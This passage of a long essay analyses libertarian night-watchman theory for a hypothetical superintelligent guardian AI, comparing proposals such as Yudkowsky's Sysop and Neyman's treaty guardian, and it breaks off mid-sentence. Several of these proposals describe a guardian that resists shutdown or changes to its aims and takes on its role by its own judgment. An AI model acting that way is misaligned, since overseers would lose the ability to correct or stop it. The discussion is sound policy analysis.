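# What counts as force and fraud when a superintelligence polices humanity

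## The rule against force and fraud, and what changes when a superintelligence enforces it

A night-watchman state is a government that only protects people from force, theft, fraud and breach of contract. It keeps police, courts and an army, but runs no schools, pays no pensions and passes no laws against gambling or drugs. The idea comes from classical liberalism, and its best-known modern defence is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Some people who worry about advanced AI have since borrowed it to imagine a guardian, a superintelligent AI far more capable than any person or institution, with the power and the task of enforcing a limited set of rules on humanity. If such an AI is going to exist, a short list of duties seems safer than a long one, and the night-watchman state's list is about the shortest available.

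### What the rule forbids and what it leaves free

The night-watchman state rests on the non-aggression rule, which forbids anyone to start using force, or its equivalents, against another person or their property. The economist Murray Rothbard, in *For a New Liberty* (1973), called it the one central axiom of libertarianism and defined aggression as "the initiation of the use or threat of physical violence" against person or property. Because the rule bans only initiation, a victim who hits back does not break it. The novelist Ayn Rand held nearly the same principle. Wright (2022), in *The Place of the Non–Initiation of Force Principle in Ayn Rand's Philosophy*, points out that her version combines a ban on starting force with a limited permission to use force against those who start it. A guardian acts entirely under that permission, so it may use force only when someone else has started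 it.

Fraud is hard to classify as force, since a swindler need never touch anyone. In her essay *The Nature of Government* (1963), Rand held that only physical force can violate a person's rights, and she classed fraud as an indirect use of it because the swindler ends up holding goods whose owner never agreed to part with them on the true terms. She treated breach of contract the same way. A man who takes a basket of eggs in exchange for a promise of potatoes, and then delivers no potatoes, keeps the eggs merely by possessing them. In both cases the "force" consists in having something without its owner's consent, so this definition of force already depends largely on ownership rather than violence.

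The rule against force and fraud leaves people free to do a great deal. Rothbard lists speech, assembly, pornography and prostitution alongside gifts, inheritance and unrestricted trade, and he knew the list would look left-wing to half his readers and right-wing to the other half. Nozick draws two consequences that many people find harder to accept. The night-watchman state may not forbid people things for their own good, and it may not force some citizens to help others, so a rich man who lets his neighbour go hungry breaks none of its rules.

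The three writers had different reasons for stopping there. Rand thought that people live by their own reasoning, that only force can cut them off from it, and that knowledge and trade follow once force is gone. Nozick started from the separateness of persons. He argued that each person has one life, and that no larger social being exists whose gain could make up for that person's loss, so nobody may sacrifice one individual for the benefit of the rest. He thought taxing people to help strangers did exactly that. Rothbard went further and rejected even the night-watchman state. He called taxation robbery and conscription slavery, and regarded the state as the chief aggressor in history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reduces the anarchist case to two charges, that a minimal state taxes people and that it suppresses rival protectors. A guardian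 with its own resources might escape the first charge but hardly the second, because it could not protect people well if it tolerated armed rivals.

None of them claimed that the short list would meet every human need. Nozick rules out only coercive ways of helping people, not voluntary ones. They also recognized that applying the list would take further work. Rand wanted government to be "an impersonal robot, with the laws as its only motive power," and wanted everyone to know in advance what the law forbade. Yet she conceded that turning the principle into statutes is "enormously complex," a job for the philosophy of law in which many errors and disagreements are possible. The rule fits into one sentence partly because she expected legislatures and judges to work out the details.

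### Boundaries and consent

Nozick states the rule more generally. He pictures a line around each person in "moral space," enclosing the body, property and labour that person has a right to control. A boundary crossing is an act that enters this area, such as punching someone or picking their pocket. It need not hurt the victim or even be noticed. Someone who sleeps in your spare room while you are away and leaves everything as it was has still crossed your boundary.

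Consent can determine whether an act counts as force. A surgeon may make the same cut as an attacker, but the patient agreed to the surgeon's. Nozick writes that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings," and he lets people consent to nearly anything, including acts that will harm them, unless they owe a third party a duty not to. Much in a libertarian order therefore depends on consent, and an enforcer has to be able to tell real consent from a signature extracted by a threat or a lie. Nozick also allows some crossings without prior consent if the person who crosses pays full compensation, a large exception with its own difficulties.

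### One violation to prevent five

Nozick's answer is that a guardian must not kill one innocent person, even to prevent five murders. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a version with three victims, but the number makes no difference to his answer.

Nozick reached this through a puzzle. He imagined an "ultraminimal" state that claims a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay for protection. Its defenders say they care about rights above all, yet they leave the poor exposed to thieves. That looks inconsistent, and it would be if caring about rights meant wanting as few violations as possible. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights." It aims to minimize rights violations rather than maximize total happiness, so it tells an agent to violate rights whenever doing so reduces the total number of violations. In his example, a mob angry about a crime is burning its way through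 a town. Punishing a man whom the authorities know to be innocent might calm the mob and save many people from worse.

The alternative is a side constraint, a limit on what an agent may itself do in pursuit of any goal. On this view, other people's rights forbid me to murder but do not require me to reduce the total number of murders. Nozick grants that this can look irrational, because if violations are so bad, it seems we should aim for fewer of them. He answers by appealing to the separateness of persons. The innocent man gains nothing from the lives that his punishment saves. The constraint still permits defensive force against an attacker, and even against what Nozick calls an innocent threat, such as a man whom someone else has thrown down a well on top of you.

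Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, agrees that people's separate lives give us reason to believe in rights of some kind, but does not see how it follows that nothing can outweigh those rights. He suggests that it may be permissible to take someone's gun without asking in order to save ten innocent people from a murderer. On his account, a person infringes a right by crossing its boundary without authorisation, and violates it only if they also lack a conclusive justification. Taking the gun infringes the owner's right but need not violate it, though the taker probably owes an apology or compensation. Nozick himself wondered in a note whether constraints might give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", but said that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

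The designer of a guardian must choose whether it should minimise violations of the rule against force and fraud or treat the rule as a side constraint on its own actions. This choice seldom affects what a police chief does, because he almost never knows that framing one man will save five. A superintelligence would face such trade-offs constantly and could often predict the results. If its goal is to minimise violations, it is permitted to detain innocent people, lie to them, or sedate a violent town in order to enforce a rule against force. A guardian under side constraints is not permitted to do any of this, so it will sometimes let people die whom it could have saved.

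Constraints alone are also not enough, because a machine that does nothing satisfies all of them and protects nobody. The obvious design is a combination that Nozick also describes, in which the machine chooses, among the acts that violate no constraint, the one that best serves its goal, here the fewest violations by other people. He mentions that the constraints could be built into the goal by giving the agent's own violations infinite negative weight. He thought this a gimmick, and it would fail in practice. Every arrest carries some small chance that the guardian has the wrong person, and a small chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss, so the guardian would never arrest anyone. With a finite weight, the guardian would again minimise total violations, only counting its own more heavily, so at a weight of 1,000 it would kill one innocent person to stop 1,001 murders.

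### The slack in human enforcement

Human police can work with vague rules because they apply them to only a small share of cases. Most minor violations go unseen, and many of those that are seen are not considered worth pursuing. Officers, prosecutors and judges deal with the rest after the event, when the facts are known and they can show mercy.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers write laws on the assumption that enforcement will be patchy and officers lenient. Its example is a one-hour drive along a commuter route where at most two police cars were waiting on any given day, and often none. An automated system sampling the car's speed continuously could have issued an ordinary driver more than 500 tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the figure comes from an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately,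 each wrote software to enforce the speed limit on data from a single commute. The rule had seemed clear-cut but turned out to need interpreting, and fraud is much less precisely defined than a speed limit.

Losing some of the slack would plainly be a gain. In Nozick's account of deterrence, someone who considers a crossing has a chance *p* of getting caught and paying costs *X* (compensation, the distress of a trial, the expense of the investigation) and a chance 1 − *p* of keeping the gain *G*. The prospect deters him, roughly, when *pX* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. For a gain of £100 and a one-in-ten chance of capture, *X* has to exceed £900. When the chance of capture is 99 per cent, a little over £1 will do. A guardian that sees nearly everything could therefore keep people from stealing with almost no punishment, which is a serious argument in its favour. The 500 tickets are absurd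 for the same reason, because the fine was reasonable only when few drivers paid it, and now every driver pays it every few seconds.

The larger change is that a superintelligence can stop violations before they happen. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) compares a concrete speed bump with a control module that slows the car by itself. A driver can still take the bump too fast and wreck her suspension, but the module leaves her no choice. Early versions of this kind of prevention already exist or are within easy reach. *Automated law enforcement* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2025) mentions filters that stop illegal uploads before anyone sees them and cars that start only for a sober driver. Prevention leaves no trial where a driver could explain that she needed to speed because her passenger was bleeding, so the enforcer must allow for that excuse in advance if it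 is to count.

A fair reply is that all this describes a stupid enforcer. Hartzog and colleagues worried that software could not weigh context or program empathy, but that worry is now dated. A superintelligence would notice the bleeding passenger before the driver did. In *Should police AI have discretion?*, the former surveillance camera commissioner Fraser Sampson quotes Lord Scarman, who reported on the Brixton riots of 1981 and called discretion "the art of suiting action to circumstance." A capable machine could practise that art. But its good judgment would not restore the slack in human enforcement. When a constable misses a petty theft, nobody has decided that the theft was acceptable, whereas a guardian that sees the theft coming, could stop it without sacrificing anything and still lets it happen has made that decision. Its designers could build in leniency by having it ignore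 trifles or act only on complaints, but they would then have to say what counts as a trifle and who may complain.

Perfect enforcement could also hold back moral and legal change. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, a note in the Connecticut Law Review, argues that some lawbreaking is useful because such change depends on it. The argument has no force for murder, but it has more at the edges of property. On a strict reading of the non-aggression rule, the Black students who sat down at segregated lunch counters in 1960 were trespassing on private premises whose owners had told them to leave. A guardian that enforced this reading would have kept them out.

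### A neighbour's bonfire

In Britain, no law forbids a man to burn hedge clippings, even if the smoke drifts over the fence. South Wales Fire and Rescue Service says the law covers only the nuisance a fire causes, and that bonfires have to be frequent to count as one. Buckinghamshire Council's *Bonfires and smoke nuisance* suggests that anyone bothered by smoke first talk to the neighbour or try mediation, and it supplies a template letter. If that fails, the government's *Garden bonfires* says the council has a duty to investigate. Arun District Council's *Smoke from domestic bonfires* says the smoke must be unreasonable to an average person, and that officers consider how much there is, how often it comes and how long it lasts. If the smoke meets that test, the man receives an abatement notice, and he risks a fine of up to £5,000 only if he ignores it. Cheshire West and Chester Council's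 *Smoke from garden bonfires* says an outright ban would be "unreasonable and difficult to enforce."

When someone lights a bonfire, the woman next door nearly always just shuts her window or mentions it over the fence, so no one in authority has to decide whether the smoke legally counts as an invasion of her garden.

A guardian in charge of enforcement would know the wind, the dampness of the wood and the state of her lungs before he strikes the match, so the difficulty of enforcement would no longer be a reason to allow the fire. If any particle that enters her garden without her consent is a boundary crossing, the guardian must prevent the fire and every barbecue on the street. If only smoke above some level counts, somebody has to choose the level and decide whether it should protect an average person or this woman, who has asthma. The council would do nothing because she has not complained,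 but the guardian can probably tell whether she doesn't mind or is afraid of him, so it needs a rule about which kinds of silence count as consent.

The answer also settles what the guardian may do to the man. Taking his matches on his own land is also a boundary crossing, and under a side constraint the guardian may do it only if the smoke would have been aggression. If the guardian decides the smoke is harmless enough and does nothing, the woman can still ask the man to stop. But the guardian will always stop her if she climbs the fence with a garden hose, so by leaving the fire alone it has ruled that he may keep it burning.

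## What proposed guardian AIs would actually police

Since 2001, writers have sketched at least five guardian AIs that would keep the peace and otherwise leave people alone. Four are named after the night watchman, but none of the five would do quite what Nozick's night-watchman state does. They would have duties that have little to do with force or fraud, and most would leave ordinary violence to someone else.

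### Five sketches

The oldest proposal is the Sysop, short for "system operator". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." It would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and do whatever the inhabitants asked, unless the request broke its rules. In Yudkowsky's examples, it would refuse requests to kill someone, use more than one's share of the solar system's resources, or upload a person's mind into a computer against their will.

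Yudkowsky came to the idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in self-governing "polises". If every new superintelligence founded a polis with its own rules, he argued, sooner or later one would turn out to be an aggressor and take over everyone who was not already behind strong defences. Strong defences would create a worse problem, because a ruling class could then torture trillions of minds inside a "hell polis" and nobody could get in to stop them. A single enforcer underneath all the polises would prevent both.

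The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, imagined a wizard rather than an AI. The wizard opens an empty archipelago where like-minded people can found communities under any rules they like, from strict Christian to strict libertarian. He could smite anyone who starts a war, but he instead sets up a united government, UniGov, with an army to stop aggressors. Alexander also puts UniGov in charge of carbon emissions, unwanted media, children and taxes before calling it "the perfect minarchist night watchman state" (a minarchist is a libertarian who accepts a minimal state).

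Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, focuses more on the next few decades. He pictures an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, which would otherwise race to build their own. He assumes that researchers have basically learned to make AIs they can trust. The guardian's main job is to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the guardian would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

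After writing the post, Neyman learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar guardian in 2022. Dalrymple's night watchman would defend boundaries, a notion close to Nozick's that Dalrymple hopes to make mathematically exact. The proposal depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is forbidden or allowed). The hypothesis concerns a list of things that can go wrong in the world, each scored zero if it has not happened and negative if it has. It holds that people could write such a list, in terms they understand, so that keeping every score near zero would very probably avert human extinction and comparable disasters. Keeping the scores there must also be feasible, because otherwise a list that banned all human activity would qualify. Since Dalrymple's standard is survival, a list could meet it without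 including burglary.

The most recent proposal is also the one set furthest in the future. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. A supplement on space suggests in passing that every probe sent to another star should carry a guardian to keep the colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops that remark into a plan. Neighbouring galaxies might not hear of a conquest for millions of years, so threats of punishment would be useless and the enforcer has to be there beforehand. It would enforce a universal code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering.

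The table sorts the duties, except for Dalrymple's, since his hypothesis is that a suitable list exists and does not supply one.

| Guardian | Plainly force, theft or breach of contract | Additions | Left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Killing; aiming weapons at people's homes; uploading or upgrading people against their will | Limits on each person's share of the solar system; no "tormentable AI"; a minimum of resources for each new mind | Whatever people do peacefully with their own share |
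| Alexander's UniGov | War between communities; coercing people who want to leave | Carbon emissions; unwanted media; laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class; taxes | Nearly everything inside a community |
| Neyman's night watchman | Invasion; genocide; large-scale bioterrorism | Rival superintelligences; tampering with the guardian; early claims to space; lock-in; underhanded bargaining | One-off murders and small disputes |
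| Forethought's nightwatchman | Seizing others' resources; destroying the universe; breach of contract, if the parties ask for enforcement | Astronomical suffering; wasteful races for territory; probes without a guardian; threats to the guardian's supremacy; perhaps taxes | All other government of the colony |

### Ordinary violence and fraud

Only the Sysop would clearly stop an ordinary murder. Neyman expects nation-states to handle murders conventionally, and Forethought would let colonists govern themselves however they wish as long as they obey the code. In the Archipelago, a person's main protection is the right to leave. Anyone unhappy can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and if the community tries to hold them back, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field." That is a strong remedy for years of oppression, but it wouldn't protect someone from being murdered by a neighbour.

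Murder can reasonably be left to the police, because states already have courts and detectives, and the proposals are mostly meant to prevent disasters that courts and detectives can't remedy. A guardian that deals only with wars and plagues also avoids most of the problems with automated speeding tickets. But someone has to decide which violence the guardian should handle. Neyman assigns genocide to the guardian and a single murder to the state. A government that shoots forty protesters falls somewhere between, and he would send such cases to a procedure for settling ambiguities.

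The arrangement also changes whom the guardian protects. On Rothbard's view of the state, a guardian that protects existing governments from invasion is protecting the worst aggressors. Neyman's guardian might even have to let China invade Taiwan. He thinks the treaty may need an explicit exception for Taiwan to get China to sign, which he says would be sad but perhaps necessary.

Fraud hardly appears in these plans. The closest thing in Neyman's is a ban on underhanded bargaining, but his example involves no deceit. In it, the United States threatens to draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. This is a difficult case of its own because Americans may lawfully draw such pictures.

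Forethought comes closer with a story about two traders. Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, will run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. The guardian in Andromeda could enforce the deal, but only if the contract provided for that. Enforcing contracts is a core duty of the night-watchman state, but here it is optional, while the rule against racing for territory applies to everyone.

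### Rivals, galaxies and children

The AI guardians all protect their own position, as Nozick's state does when it suppresses private armies. This job is much bigger for a guardian whose most likely challenger is another AI. Neyman would have the guardian block any training run that might produce a rival superintelligence, or else audit the result, possibly with extensive oversight of the training itself. The guardian would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. It is hard to say whether building a rival counts as aggression, but in practice this duty turns a peacekeeper into the supervisor of the AI industry. Neyman would soften this by having the guardian keep improving itself so that it can safely tolerate stronger and stronger AIs beneath it, though everyone else's progress would then depend on how fast the guardian improves.

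The additions depart furthest from libertarian principles in their treatment of space. Neyman imagines that England signed a treaty in 1700 giving the other powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He would call the treaty illegitimate today, because those governments could not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. So if Singapore bought a large piece of the universe early on and sent probes to settle it, the guardian should stop the probes. But Singapore would have paid for its piece without attacking or deceiving anyone. Nozick's state would normally defend a voluntary purchase, and a sale is not usually undone because the seller didn't know what the thing would be worth. The complaint about later generations is stronger, but it concerns who owned the galaxy to begin with.

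The plan in *AI 2040* is nearly the opposite. It gives people permanent claims to space and lets them sell those claims. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this would let those who are rich when superintelligence arrives buy other people's galaxies. Since lifespan would ultimately depend on energy, the post argues, the owner of one galaxy might die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. It proposes forbidding people to sell, lease or pledge their shares, and compares free sale to post-Soviet privatization, when ordinary Russians sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers ended up in control. A guardian enforcing this ban would have to stop trades that both sides wanted. The same guardian might therefore defend a claim to a galaxy, cancel it, or stop its owner from selling it, depending on the treaty.

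A guardian that bans war can't stay out of disputes between countries either. A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that countries now bargain with war as the last resort. Under a ban, something else has to happen when talks fail, and whichever side that outcome favors can hold out for it. On Earth, the guardian could fall back on existing property rights, but nobody owns the other galaxies yet.

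Other additions protect people who can't yet protect themselves. Yudkowsky worried that minds living as software could copy themselves very fast. If the Sysop divided the solar system afresh each time a new mind appeared, the copies could reduce everyone to poverty within three seconds. He suggested dividing the matter once, among the six billion people then alive, and recording who owned what from then on. Anyone who created a new mind would also have to give it a "Minimum Living Space", perhaps enough computing power to run and form memories until the end of the universe. Fixed shares already protect everyone else, so the minimum protects only the new mind. It is a small piece of welfare law, which a night-watchman state doesn't have. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the minimum might be unnecessary if computing power grew faster than anyone could copy themselves.

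The ban on a "tormentable AI" is harder to classify. If an AI can suffer and has rights, tormenting it is plainly force. Yudkowsky's Sysop, however, would stop anyone from even creating such an AI on a home computer, because they might torment it. An enforcer that can step in before the torment starts hardly needs this wider ban. *AI 2040* also proposes outlawing torture and slavery, and concedes that an advanced superintelligence might need "non-trivial reflection" to work out exactly where the limits lie.

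Alexander argues that the right to leave is little use to a child who has never heard of anywhere else, or who believes that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities and how to reach them. Adults can exploit the right to leave. Parents might move to a high-tax community for its schools and move out once their children are grown, so UniGov charges them extra tax after they go.

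Regulating carbon and media fits poorly with Alexander's own argument. Earlier in the essay, he separates a strict principle of harm, under which government may object only to direct harms like broken legs and picked pockets, from a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. He warns that the loose principle would revive all the old fights over whose way of life is harmful. The harms from emissions and broadcasts are clearly indirect. His solution for media is clever, because each community decides how much contact it wants with the others. UniGov then only has to know who asked not to receive a television programme, without judging whether it corrupts anyone. The same solution doesn't work for carbon, because a community cannot opt out of the atmosphere.

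### Few prohibitions, little intrusion, little discretion

People who call a guardian AI minimal may mean that it forbids few things, that it intrudes little on people's lives, or that it has little discretion, following rules written in advance and almost never relying on its own judgment. A guardian that is minimal in one of these senses may not be minimal in the others.

Forethought's universal code is very short, but Forethought accepts that enforcing it would probably require "fairly extensive" surveillance, which might cover every large industrial facility in a star system. The guardian would have to notice attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or blind the guardian itself. It would probably also have to audit what computers are running. Forethought notes that a computer running hedonium plausibly looks about the same from space as one running copies of Earl. Presumably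 a computer full of suffering minds would look the same too. Forethought hopes that the guardian would not need to watch individuals.

The guardians would be intrusive because a single failure could be catastrophic. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10<sup>15</sup> systems. If each system's guardian had a one-in-10<sup>15</sup> chance of ever failing, one failure would still be expected somewhere, and one is enough if physics allows someone to set off a chain reaction that destroys the universe. Forethought is less concerned about tax enforcement, since a few evaders would not end the universe. Two rules of equal length can therefore need very different amounts of surveillance. Forethought also suggests that the guardians could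 switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, although nothing would then prevent mass suffering within a galaxy.

Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only the narrow code.

The Sysop is nearly the reverse. Yudkowsky thought a person who disliked interference need never notice it in everyday life. He could do anything with the matter he controlled until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, and then he would get an "illegal operation" error, like a computer user whose program has crashed. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to show that an all-powerful guardian need not be meddlesome, and he was right about that. However, to refuse only the laser, the Sysop would have to examine everything else the person did with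 his matter, so he would have no privacy from it even though he kept nearly all his freedom of action.

The Sysop's discretion is close to total. In a mailing-list message of March 2001, Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion that anyone would program the AI to be a Sysop. He said a superintelligence that cared about people would take on the role if it judged this best for them, and would give it up if it came to judge otherwise. The short list of refusals is therefore his prediction of what such a mind would choose, and only the Sysop's own judgment binds it to the list. This much discretion is defensible, since a mind wise enough to be trusted with the solar system may well make better decisions than any list would allow, but it makes the Sysop very different from Rand's impersonal robot.

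Neyman's guardian would trouble most people less than either. It ignores burglars, and he guesses that catching even bioterrorists would not take very intrusive surveillance. But his list of things to prevent is the longest of the AI proposals, and some of its terms can be read broadly or narrowly. For example, he wants to prevent entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism, which he counts as a kind of lock-in. Suppose a ruling party wins its eighth election in a row with the help of very good AI advisers. The guardian has to decide whether the party is popular or entrenched, and a mistake would mean either overriding the voters or leaving them under authoritarian rule. Neyman would let a panel of people, or a simulation of one, settle such questions, which would shift some discretion from the guardian to the panel.

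A shorter list of prohibitions often gives a guardian more discretion. The single rule "Prevent harm" would let it do almost anything. In Forethought's version of this trade-off, rogue actors will find ways around the wording of a code that is too minimal, while a code that is too broad and too hard to change could shut off moral and social progress. Dalrymple's hypothesis is attractive because, if it is right, a list can be both short and exact enough to leave the guardian little to decide. Even then, the guardian may be intrusive. Enforcing the one-line rule "Nobody may build a pandemic virus" could require a sensor in every laboratory on Earth.

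## Why force cannot be defined without saying who owns what and who counts

A woman comes home after three months abroad and finds a man living in the house. He has changed the locks and refuses to leave, so she takes him by the arm and pulls him out into the street. A camera would record the same movements whoever owned the house, but ownership determines who the aggressor is. If the house is hers, she is defending it, and he is the aggressor even though he never touched anyone. If she sold it to him before she left, she has broken in and assaulted him.

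A guardian therefore can't tell just by watching which of them to stop. It needs to know who owns the house, and the non-aggression rule doesn't specify that. In the words of *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, "what constitutes initiation of force turns on what constitutes a violation of rights."

Philosophers call a definition of force moralised if it depends on a prior judgment about who has a right to what. Zwolinski (2016), in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, concludes that libertarians who rely on such a definition have a principle about protecting property rights rather than about prohibiting aggression. They also can't defend property rights by arguing that taking property is force, as many of them want to, because under their definition taking it is force only if the owner already has a right to it.

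Despite this circularity, a guardian could still work if its designers gave it a land registry and told it to enforce whatever the registry contains, but the registry's contents would then determine most of its rulings. The Libertarianism.org essay points out that virtually all titles to land lead back to conquest, including the English titles that began with William the Conqueror, whom Thomas Paine described as "a French bastard landing with an armed Banditti." Courts seldom go back that far, but a superintelligence could probably reconstruct much more of the history. If keeping goods without their owner's consent is a kind of force, as Rand thought, it might find that a great many landlords are using force now. Someone would have to pick a date before which theft no longer counts. Many legal systems already do something similar on a small scale by giving land to whoever has occupied it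 openly for long enough. Under such a rule, the man in the kitchen could eventually become the owner, and evicting him could then count as force.

### Hale on property as coercion

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that protecting property does more than keep the peace, because the law forbids non-owners to handle an owner's things even when they would do so without violence. Police who carry a peaceful squatter off the property, for example, are the first to use physical force. Hale was responding to a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver, who held that a government protecting an owner only prevents other people from using force against him.

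Hale thought the owner's power to lift this prohibition mattered more. An owner will let you eat a particular bag of peanuts for five cents. No law forbids a penniless man to eat in general, but the law of property forbids him to eat any of the food that exists, because somebody owns all of it. He can't grow his own either, because somebody owns every field. He therefore has to accept some employer's terms or starve, and in Hale's view the law has put him in that position. Workers also coerce employers into paying more than they would like by threatening to withhold their labour. But Hale wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it."

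Hale also saw that it is circular to define coercion as threatening to break a duty. If coercion means getting your way by threatening to break a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, even one that lets masters whip their slaves. If it means getting your way by threatening to break a moral duty, then calling some kind of pressure coercive only repeats the judgment that it is wrong. Hale preferred to use the word without any moral judgment.

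*Are Markets Coercive?*, a reply to Hale's modern followers, notes that his reasoning about property applies equally to bodies. The state also backs my right to keep my kidneys, so by that reasoning I coerce a patient who will die without one when I refuse to donate. If coercion is everywhere, a mandate to stop it is useless. The essay proposes keeping Hale's descriptive sense of the word but grading cases by how much they matter, so that a company town is worrying and a competitive market with a decent safety net usually isn't. This seems the right way to judge an economy, but a guardian that used it would have to weigh the merits of labour markets, which is a much broader task than stopping physical violence.

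Hale's point about property holds despite the kidney objection, and perfect enforcement makes it more serious. His penniless man could at least steal a loaf and hope nobody noticed, but a guardian that prevents every theft would remove that option.

### Owning yourself

Many libertarians would begin with the body instead, holding that each person owns herself and that rights over other things follow from that. The law professor Barbara Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism*, argued that very little follows from self-ownership. She was reviewing left-libertarians, who hold that people fully own themselves but that land, minerals and other natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way.

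Fried drew on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who showed in the 1910s that ownership is a bundle of separate entitlements. One person can own an estate in name while others have the right to live on it, farm it, mine it or walk across it. Each entitlement also takes something from somebody else. If the owner may run a meat-rendering plant, her neighbours have no power to stop the smell. Giving you more control over your body likewise often leaves me with less control over mine.

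Fried offers some awkward cases. I stand two feet away and blow smoke in your face. I imitate your voice in a commercial. My fist grazes your nose by accident on a crowded street, or I hit you because you have threatened to attack me. Most readers will have a firm view about who is in the right, but she doubts that the concept of self-ownership helped them reach it.

Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, answered with a definition. To own something fully is to have five kinds of right over it:

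- to control its use;
- to receive compensation if someone uses it without permission;
- to enforce these rights;
- to transfer them to others;
- not to lose any of them without consent.

Full self-ownership is the strongest set of ownership rights a person can have over herself while other people have the same rights over everything else.

My freedom to use my hammer doesn't conflict with your right that nobody smash your car. Owning the hammer means only that I need nobody else's permission to use the hammer itself. To smash your car I must also use the car, and for that I need your permission. For the same reason, I need your permission to hit your nose even though the fist is mine.

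This settles some of Fried's cases. Vallentyne and colleagues count any physical effect on a thing as a use of it, so blowing smoke in your face uses your body without permission. Imitating your voice has no physical effect on you, so it seems to be allowed. The other two cases are harder. Vallentyne and colleagues admit that no single set of rights is the strongest once somebody has broken the rules, because a stronger right to hit back leaves the person who struck first with less protection. They are also reluctant to apply their definition strictly to accidents, since it would then imply that I violate your self-ownership if, while putting out a dangerous fire, I send a chip of stone a hundred yards and it lightly flicks your hand. They prefer a looser version that leaves the answer open when the risk was tiny, the harm trivial or unforeseeable, or the benefit to others enormous.

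Fried (2005), in *Left-libertarianism, once more*, repeated that self-ownership is indeterminate. The left-libertarians seem to be right on this narrow point, though, because their looser version of self-ownership still firmly forbids acts that are very likely to injure someone seriously without her consent, at least when no catastrophe is at stake. A guardian could stop stabbings on that basis without a theory of who owns land.

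It couldn't deal with the squatter, because the hammer example works only if we already know whose car it is. In a footnote, Vallentyne and colleagues raise an extreme version of this problem, in which someone else owns the whole world outside your body and won't let you be anywhere in it. You would own yourself fully but be trespassing wherever you stood. They repair the definition by adding that the owner must let you occupy the space you are in. So self-ownership needs at least one rule about who may use the world, and it leaves most of the others open. Vallentyne later grants, in *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson* (2013), that radical right-libertarianism and radical left-libertarianism are both compatible with giving everyone the most equal freedom from interference. He writes that "all the hard work is in justifying one set of rights rather than another."

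### Defining force as physical contact

A designer might try to avoid deciding who owns what and who counts by leaving rights out of the definition of force. Many libertarians already define aggression in a narrow, physical sense, according to *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*. The superintelligence would then only need to watch for blows, grabs and bullets, and camera footage would be enough to identify them.

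A physical definition of force misses a lot of theft. A bank clerk who moves your savings into his own account touches only a keyboard, and a thief can wheel away an unlocked bicycle without coming near its owner. A participant in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a discussion of Dalrymple's plan, gives a much worse example. An AI automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has attacked nobody. Another participant replied that if the AI had promised to support people, stopping would be theft from them. That may be correct, but it treats a broken promise as theft, so the definition again depends on what people have a right to.

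The same definition covers surgeons, boxers, parents who drag a child out of the road, and people who fight back. The usual exceptions for consent and self-defence would exempt the boxers and most of the surgeons, but a small child or an unconscious patient can't consent. The exceptions wouldn't exempt the woman with the squatter, because she was the first to touch anyone.

A guardian that applied this physical definition would have to protect the squatter. If he then went out and the owner changed the locks back, it would have to protect her. The definition therefore assumes a theory of property, in which a place belongs to whoever is in it at the moment. A human society that lived by that rule would still have some informal ways of removing unwanted occupants, but under perfect enforcement, anyone who found an empty house could keep it for as long as he stayed inside.

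### Boundaries as flows of information

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) tried to define boundaries without relying on property law or physical contact. Dalrymple hopes to build his night watchman on this mathematics. Critch's definition starts from the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens one part of the world off from the rest. Once you know the state of the blanket, knowing about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside. Critch calls his version directed because he separates the part of the blanket that carries influence inward from the part that carries it outward.

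At each moment *t*, he divides the state of the whole world, *W*, into four parts:

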